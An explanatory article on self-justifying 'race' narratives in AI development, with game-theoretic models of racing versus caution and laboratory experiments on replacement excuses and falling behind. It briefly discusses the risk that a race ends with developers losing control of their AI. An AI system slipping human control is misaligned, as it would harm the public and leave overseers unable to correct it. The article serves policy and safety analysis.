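# Self-justifying narratives in competitive AI development and their effect on safety decisions

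## What a self-justifying narrative is and the forms it takes in AI

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often explain a risky decision by pointing to a rival. On May 21, 2026, hours before a planned White House ceremony, US President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on vetting the most powerful AI models before release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". The push for vetting had followed alarm among banks and other institutions that new models, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could find security holes in the world's software (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026).

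Trump's remark is a self-justifying narrative, an account in which an actor presents its own risky conduct as defensive or necessary. The actor can be a company, a ministry, a head of state or a critic of any of these. In AI, the account usually appeals to an AI race, a competition in which developers or states try to reach advanced capabilities before their rivals. Many people who give such accounts work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current models or models close to them.

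A self-justifying narrative may be true or false. If a reckless rival really is close behind, holding back may do harm. Some scholars also defend speed for reasons unrelated to profit. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make relations between the great powers more stable. AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects unbridled competition to end in disaster. Asking who benefits from each view would not settle their disagreement.

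### Three questions to put to any such account

1. Does the account describe the rival correctly?
2. Would restraint leave the actor, or the world, worse off?
3. Does this particular risk follow from the answer?

A correct description of a rival covers both what it can do and what it is trying to do, and people often have good evidence about one and very little about the other. The question about restraint separates the company's losses from the public's because a company that delays a product may lose customers while the public loses nothing. Speakers most easily skip the last question. Even if the rival is dangerous and a lead over it is valuable, they still have to show that a particular shortened test or missing safeguard protects the lead, and that the protection is worth the added danger. An article in Lawfare makes this point about regulation, granting that American superiority in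 AI can bring some benefit at the margin but denying that this benefit justifies dropping the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology receives.

These questions can be applied to the May episode. Trump described the United States as ahead, which, if correct, would seem to leave some time to spare. It was open to dispute whether the review would have used much of that time. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Senate policy fellow, told the Associated Press that testing the most capable models before release was reasonable but might greatly reduce innovation and speed. On June 2, Trump signed an order after all, setting up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Competition with China had hardly eased in twelve days, so the competition cannot have ruled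 out every kind of review.

It may have ruled out a long period of early access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) called the May and June versions nearly identical, while SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) described the signed one as narrower. The stated reason for the postponement may not have been the only one. SiliconANGLE mentioned reported pushback from prominent technology executives, and some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend. A speaker's justification is evidence, sometimes weak, of why a decision was made.

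### The main forms

The most familiar form is the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", which people use to justify an act they would otherwise think wrong. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI and how to overcome them. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads it as ending in a commitment to race because others will go ahead regardless. That is a critic's summary, but it shows the logic clearly. If the harm will happen anyway, abstaining changes only who does it. The excuse is weaker if the substitute would have arrived two years later or done the work more carefully, because the person who went first is then responsible for that difference. Experimenters have also tested how the excuse affects people's willingness to cause harm.

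Other speakers warn of domination by a rival. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense contractor Palantir, has said that "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", a line that appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Such statements often rest on a chain of reasoning that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most AI research. Progress will then speed up for whoever has the best systems, so even a small lead will grow. The leader will use that lead to develop new weapons, cyberattacks and missile defenses, until it can neutralize its opponents' forces, including nuclear ones, with little harm to itself. Strategists call that position a decisive strategic advantage. The doctrine also assumes that the winner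 keeps control of its AI. People who accept the rest of the chain but doubt this assumption conclude that the race could end with no human winner.

A gentler version is that a responsible actor should lead. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's reasoning that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. The word "regardless" keeps the replacement excuse, and the rest adds a claim about the developer's character. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, this would be right if unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals other than those its makers intend) could destroy humanity and one group knew how to align it. Everyone should then want that group to arrive first. The post adds that nobody yet knew how. Methods have improved but remain imperfect. Without a reliable one, the argument depends on who would be less careless.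 Outsiders can't easily judge that, and insiders are tempted to judge it in their own favor.

Sometimes the speaker names no replacement and treats the competition itself as inevitable. In a January 2026 strategy memo on military AI from the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", and that commanders had to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. A prediction that the race will last does not show which of those dangers is greater. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of this kind makes the present course of the technology look inevitable and wins AI companies government patronage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the claim of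 inevitability, arguing that no actor is guaranteed to race and that each becomes less likely to do so if the others refrain.

The last common form is the claim that an actor must be at the frontier to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies several unstated assumptions in this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and it would have to want a safety regime.

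One merit of Aschenbrenner's argument is that observers can partly check it by watching whether actors who hold a lead use any of that lead to improve safety. Trump's behavior in the spring of 2026 is mixed evidence. He first cited the lead as a reason against the review, then accepted a month of voluntary review.

### How fear of a rival feeds itself

Each of these forms depends on what the speaker believes about someone else. Three ideas from the study of international relations and public opinion help explain how such beliefs can be mistaken or become true.

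A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes to protect itself look threatening to the other, which responds in kind. For example, one government might build AI tools to find weaknesses in its own networks. Its rival cannot tell whether those tools will be used to patch holes or exploit them, so it assumes the worst and builds its own. The first government then sees the buildup it feared, even if neither side wanted to attack. Rendall and colleagues think that AI could make the problem severe, because a state that believes the first to reach superintelligence might dominate the world has reason to fear any sign of progress abroad. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments can therefore reach different estimates of who is ahead from the same evidence.

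Threat inflation means describing a rival's strength or intentions as more dangerous than the available evidence supports. It need not involve lying. Rendall and colleagues think some people who tell the American story of a race with China probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. They point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that in similar past cases, groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation overstated foreign threats. Such an interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Transformer's article, though sharply critical of the industry, acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. People can also understate a threat, so a critic who dismisses a rival's progress needs as much evidence as a contractor who emphasizes it.

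A self-fulfilling belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. Suppose that neither of two governments is racing, but one becomes convinced that the other is. It pours in money, restricts exports and classifies research. The other government concludes that it faces a determined competitor and speeds up too, which makes the original belief correct. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this can happen even when both sides are sensible. They tentatively conclude from the likely payoffs that racing is in a state's interest only if its opponent also races, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote that paper too, so its agreement with theirs is not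 independent confirmation. Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, also calls the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

This possibility makes it harder to judge whether an account describes the rival correctly. Any answer has to be tied to a particular date. It also requires an estimate of what the rival would be doing if the speaker had behaved differently, which is much harder to observe than a budget or a benchmark score.

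### The decisions at stake

Beliefs about rivals bear on specific decisions by developers, military officials and legislators. Developers decide how long to test a model, whether to release it, which safeguards to attach and whether to pause training. Some have safety policies that make keeping a safeguard conditional on what competitors do. Military officials decide how much testing a system needs before soldiers use it. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the Pentagon now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Legislators decide what to require of everyone. As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer.

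Developers most often say they have no choice when the question is whether to pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Yet OpenAI had paused its own model training that summer after a security breach involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can pause alone, at least after a shock, but how long it can stay paused depends on how quickly others would overtake it.

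### Race rhetoric and actual races

It helps to distinguish talk of an AI race from an actual race, since each can do damage. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was early to make this distinction. It assessed the potential risks of both the race narrative and an actual competitive race to develop AI, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, as industry research groups competed for scarce talent and states such as China announced ambitious goals for global leadership.

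The separation matters because either can occur without the other. A legislature that drops a testing requirement because it fears a foreign program loses the protection even if that program turns out not to exist. Two companies that watch each other's release dates can cut their testing week by week without anyone publicly justifying it.

Several writers have since developed the case against arms-race rhetoric. *Mainframes*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that the mere perception of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect investments in safety. According to a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), the Cambridge researcher Heather Roff argued that AI competition spans whole economies and is not really an arms race, and that describing it in military terms could bring about policies that make actual conflict more likely. The cyberspace scholar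 Chris Demchak agreed that the competition was not in itself an arms race, but saw a possible threat in a rising, authoritarian China focused on technological supremacy.

These arguments concern the possible effects of rhetoric, not measured ones, but they bear on which remedy to choose. Where the harm comes from how people talk about AI development, describing it differently may help, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for ways to frame the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. Where developers or states really are racing, changing the description will not be enough, because each would still need some assurance that the others had slowed down too.

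## When rivalry really forces risk: what the formal models show

A developer that says its rival leaves it no choice is making a claim about incentives. Researchers can state that claim exactly and work out when it holds by using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Suppose two developers each choose between working carefully and racing, without seeing the other's choice. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that is careful while its rival races gets 0. These payoffs reflect what each developer values, so harm to the public counts only as far as the developer cares about it. The remaining payoff, for racing against a careful rival, determines which game the two are playing.

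| A developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in an assurance game | 2 |

If the missing number is 5, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a developer certain that its rival will be careful does better by racing. If the two meet only once, they will stop racing only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty for racing.

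If the missing number is 3, the developers are in an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma. Each developer now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or races. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. The average payoff is then 4*p* for being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing, so being careful is better when *p* is above 2/3.

Suppose each developer is initially 80 percent sure that the other will be careful. Being careful has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both are careful. Then a lobbyist or a minister persuades each that the other is probably racing, and their confidence drops to 50 percent. Being careful now has an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5, so both race. The technology is as dangerous as before and victory is worth the same, but each developer gets 2 instead of 4, and each sees its rival racing,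 as it was told to expect. In a prisoner's dilemma, the story would have made no difference, since both would have raced anyway.

The 2/3 threshold comes from the payoffs in the example and is not an estimate for real AI development. If a race is more dangerous than the developers thought, so that two racers get 1 each instead of 2, the threshold falls to 1/2. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the role of trust in a richer model. Two firms advance a technology until they stop for good, and as long as either continues, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Neither firm knows whether its rival is rational or will never stop under any circumstances. With the payoffs fixed and little trust that the rival is rational, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning alone) is a race that ends in disaster. At medium trust, rational firms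 may either stop at once or race forever. At high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The numbers in one worked example imply that a joint stop becomes possible once each firm sees about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. This threshold is low because continuing to race is so dangerous in that example.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. Each team can choose any safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

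Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The limit μ reflects how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is small, a team can overtake most rivals by dropping its precautions.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to reality in 2013, since groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that trims its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the amount trimmed divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, trimming only adds risk. The two effects balance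 at *s* = μ/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. It can choose that level and still win because the runner-up could draw level only by taking no precautions, and would then be certain to cause a disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

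Armstrong and colleagues also solved a case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (μ) | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

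In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength. A team without this information sets its precautions for the average case, while a team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. A leader that knows the gap is wide can relax, but this does not offset the added risk when the gap is narrow. When enmity is low and corner-cutting is very effective, it is safer for all teams to know everyone's strength than for each to know only its own (last row of the table), so the abstract's claim that danger grows the more teams know about each other is too broad.

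The result also depends on the rules of the game, in which each team chooses once and cannot respond to a rival's move, check a rival's precautions or make an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that revealing rivals' capabilities can lead states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close.

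When firms can respond to each other, secrecy can become more dangerous than openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. They risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, they race. At intermediate risk, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can last, much as in the assurance game. At high risk, mutual racing breaks down because a leader would gain by slowing down alone. If a firm can hide its newest models for a while, it can race unseen and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, so at intermediate risk restraint may survive only if the models stay hidden briefly. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas these firms can also use it to respond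 when a rival abandons restraint.

Even then, openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, the faster a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the less it loses by continuing until then. At medium trust, this temptation to wait can prevent a joint stop that slower news would have allowed.

### The case for racing

Someone making the best argument for racing would concede that racing is dangerous but assume that a rival will press on whatever anyone else does. In the two-game example, *p* is then zero, and racing yields 2 instead of 0 in either game. If advanced AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, and the rival would use it that way, coming second might be nearly as bad as a disaster. If the rival's haste already creates most of the danger, joining the race adds little to it.

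A lead may also give a developer time for safety work. A developer nine months ahead of a reckless rival can pause for six months to work on safety when its models become dangerous and still finish first. If the two were level, the pause would put it behind. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead on alignment rests on this reasoning. In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information case, the leader also becomes safer as its lead grows.

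Proponents add that safety research needs frontier models, an argument that *Against racing to AGI* sets out before disputing its conclusion. Findings from weaker models may not carry over to powerful ones, and powerful models can do some of the research themselves. On this view, slowing frontier development also slows safety research, and six months studying a nearly dangerous model might be worth more than a year studying weaker ones.

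A lead might restrain the rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. This strengthens the case for having a lead but weakens the premise that the rival will press on regardless.

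These models support having a lead more than racing for one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability is a matter of luck, so a developer gives up nothing to get a lead, while a real developer usually has to win its lead through speed. Not every leader will use its lead for safety, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader may pause when safety knowledge is close behind capability, but when safety knowledge is far behind and the most safety work remains, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting.

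Even a leader that starts level with safety knowledge may refuse to slow down if it expects its rival to race throughout. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing until the rival catches up earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but a firm that cares about nothing except profit would still race. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society.

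### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant, for the sake of argument, that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner decisive power. They still think racing is a mistake, and part of their reasoning counts against the claim that a lead gives a developer more time. If racing doubles the speed of development, stronger models replace each generation twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to learn from it and work with it.

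Suppose that unhurried development would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months, while racing gets there in 12 and produces a six-month lead. If the winner spends the whole lead on safety, researchers have had 18 months instead of 24. Whether racing is to blame for the missing six months depends on what the rival would have done otherwise. If the rival would have reached that level in 18 months anyway, the full 24 months were never available, and the racer at least controls the last six months. But if the rival sped up only because it saw someone else racing, the race reduced the time for safety work that it was supposed to protect. Proponents of racing can answer that late months are worth more than early ones, but nobody knows by how much.

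The two philosophers also argue that racing weakens a developer's ability to stop. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous capabilities, which helps little if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to act on a bad result. The lead may also be fragile, since rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the data centers where its successor is being trained. A small lead might not bring domination anyway, if that requires being many generations ahead. Solving alignment would still leave other dangers, including deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do as their owners ask. Those dangers call for laws and agreements, which take time however fast the research goes.

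Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons against it. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

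*Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion by revising a payoff table in stages. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint pays 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because domination is uncertain. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation reduces the risks and may ease military tension. With these revised payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back exceeds 1/3.

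They put little weight on the numbers and ask readers to look at the ordering. But the ordering depends on the last revision. In the version before it, a state does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so it never does worse by racing. Anyone who doubts that rival states could cooperate usefully on AI can accept that version and keep racing. In all four versions of the table, racing is also the best response to a rival that is sure to race. The two authors take no position on that case, partly because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, and racing makes extinction appreciably more likely, holding back could be right even then.

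### Which game are the actors in?

The researcher Katja Grace separates the claim that many groups are building AI as fast as they can from the claim that doing so is in their own interest, which people often confuse. She compares the groups to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A neighboring city's hurry is no reason to want the biggest horse. People use the word "race" to justify imposing large risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments require incentives that reward speed, and the fact that groups are hurrying doesn't show that such incentives exist.

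The two-game example supports her argument. Mutual racing is a stable outcome in both games, so an observer cannot tell whether two developers are racing because of the payoffs or only because they mistrust each other. If mistrust is the cause, talks and inspections are worth trying, and a developer that rules them out is helping to create the situation it complains about.

Executives' statements are limited evidence of which game developers are in. In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A preference for slowing down together fits either game, since players in a prisoner's dilemma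 also prefer mutual care to mutual racing. Hassabis's answer is more informative, because in a prisoner's dilemma he would do better to keep going while the others paused. But the answer didn't commit him to anything, and a developer that meant to keep going would have every reason to say the same.

Modelers cannot settle by calculation whether rivalry forces states to take risks, because they first have to choose the payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and arrives at mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring both countries the most growth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a state that races, then varies the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, the advantage of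 winning, the gap between the two states and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Depending on these values, both states pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, so the claim "we have no choice" can be true for the laggard alone.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, and the harm from losing control is whatever a government believes it to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see that harm as greater, which would make a pause more attractive. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Dung is another co-author. Much of the paper's evidence consists of open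 letters and opinion polls, which show that many people are worried, but not what a government would give up to avoid the danger if it also feared losing to a rival.

The models leave out much else. Most treat a state or a company as a single decision-maker that calculates correctly. But in the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers reacted more to their rival's moves and their own position than to the size of the risk. A company and its government may also be in different games. Two AI companies competing for customers could face a prisoner's dilemma while their governments, which risk war, face an assurance game. The measured gap between American and Chinese AI models helps estimate the size of a lead, but the payoff from racing against a careful rival also depends on what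 the lead is worth and how much danger the race adds.

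## Experiments on excuses, falling behind and misreading a rival

Economists and political scientists have run experiments on parts of the race story, testing whether people behave as the models assume and whether a good excuse changes what they do. The subjects were volunteers, mostly playing for small sums of money.

### The replacement excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether market competition leads people to use the replacement excuse. They gave subjects a chance to act selfishly and varied whether another subject could take the same action if the first one declined. They also compared actions that a social norm classified as immoral with actions that no norm covered. Subjects were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could step in, but only if no norm covered the action.

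Bartling and Özdemir were more cautious in the journal version (2023), writing only that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse. If the 2017 conclusion is right, a firm professional norm against releasing poorly tested AI models would make the excuse ineffective, but the 2023 conclusion implies only that such a norm might help.

Other evidence that markets weaken morals was disputed. Armin Falk and Nora Szech found that 45.9 percent of participants who decided alone were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9 percent of those who traded in a market. But the traders decided repeatedly and the others only once. Later researchers found that the difference disappeared when both groups decided repeatedly.

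Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, noticed that there was little room for the replacement excuse in markets where each trader could buy or sell only one unit, because a person who refused to trade often reduced the total number of trades. They set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, and varied how many units each trader could trade. Every trade earned the buyer and seller money, but the experimenters then cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines.

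| Market | Units per trader | Could one person's refusal reduce total trade? | Share who tried to trade for a tiny gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1 | Often | 16% |
| MULTI | 3, in a market three times as large | Often | 32% |
| FULL | Enough to serve the whole market | No, if the others kept trading | 83% |

Trade in FULL was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would have done. This could be because a few unscrupulous traders had taken over the market, which the one-unit limit would have prevented, or because ordinary traders had told themselves that refusing to trade would save no vaccines.

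The 83 percent figure is already evidence against the idea that a few selfish traders took over the markets. Ziegler and colleagues also filled some markets with people whose earlier private choices put them near the middle of the moral range, and told them so. Traders in these markets became just as selfish as those in the others. In further sessions, traders in FULL saw themselves as more replaceable than traders in MULTI did, and those who saw themselves as more replaceable traded more.

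That last pattern could mean that selfish people expect others to be selfish. The version that Ziegler and colleagues published in the Journal of the European Economic Association in 2024 is some evidence against this. They showed traders selected information from earlier sessions, which led some to expect more activity from others, and those traders became more active themselves. This experiment comes closest of those on excuses to testing a race narrative, because the experimenters changed what people believed about their competitors without changing the rules of the market.

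Traders still considered the trades inappropriate. Of 1,022 participants, 841 rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself when €1.50 could have gone to UNICEF. After trading, participants in all three markets rated trading about equally inappropriate, and only slightly less so than people who had decided alone. Most traders in FULL made trades that they and their fellow participants rated as inappropriate.

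This finding fits poorly with the 2017 claim that a norm stops people from using the replacement excuse. One possible reason is that traders in FULL could watch others carry on over four market periods, so they may have thought nobody followed the norm. Ziegler and colleagues think the case for regulating a market is stronger when its participants disapprove of what they do there. If they mean what they say, AI executives who ask governments to restrain the whole field are in a similar position.

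The excuse in FULL was true, since a trader who withdrew would have saved no donations while others stood ready to trade. But those others were ready partly because they expected everyone else to trade, and if all of them had refused, UNICEF would have lost no donations. What traders in the multi-unit markets saw also misled them about each other. When Ziegler and colleagues asked them afterward how their fellow traders had chosen in private at the start, their guesses were too pessimistic. An AI executive who watches a competitor shorten its tests may likewise conclude that the competitor does not care about safety, when the people there are using the same excuse about the executive's own company.

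### Falling behind in a laboratory race

Nobody could fall behind in these markets. Fernández Domingos and Han studied the pressure of falling behind by pairing volunteers online as heads of two companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

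Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But the winner could suffer a setback at the end and lose all the points earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

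These rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for a player in a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | One Unsafe move against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

When the maximum risk was 10 percent, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so "unsafe" play was hardly a failure. At 60 or 90 percent, the race would have been an assurance game if both players had to pick one policy for its whole length. But they chose again each round, and one Unsafe move could break a tie and win the entire prize. The reward for that move barely fell as the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent.

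From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and 90 percent conditions. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured by having each person pick one of six gambles, also did not predict Unsafe choices, although the researchers had expected it to.

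The researchers added the 10 percent condition later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that condition chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Simple comparisons with the other two conditions show statistically significant differences, which could be a response to lower risk or could reflect differences between the samples. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent condition and 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The effect of the condition was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, other personal traits and, in most versions, the course of the race.

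After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. This estimate applies to players whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average.

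The association is weaker in the type of model the researchers had planned to use, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient in that model is 0.282, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent, and it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from one player's reaction to the other.

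The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, makes a claim about race position, and the evidence for that is thinner. In the two models that estimate a single effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though neither result reaches the usual standard of significance. The expected pattern appears when the effect of position can vary with both players' last moves. The fullest model then gives these results:

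| Moves in the previous round | Effect of each extra step of lead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | Multiplied by 0.74 |
| Own move Safe, rival's Unsafe | Multiplied by 0.92 |
| Own move Unsafe, rival's Safe | Multiplied by 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | Multiplied by 1.23 |

After a round in which both players had been careful, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe (*p* = 0.048), but this result is not significant without a control for the player's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. These cases were common, since players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

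The effect of race position is also hard to separate from players' own habits in this game. Safe and Unsafe moves each covered a fixed distance, so a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. A player's lead therefore partly reflects that player's own recklessness.

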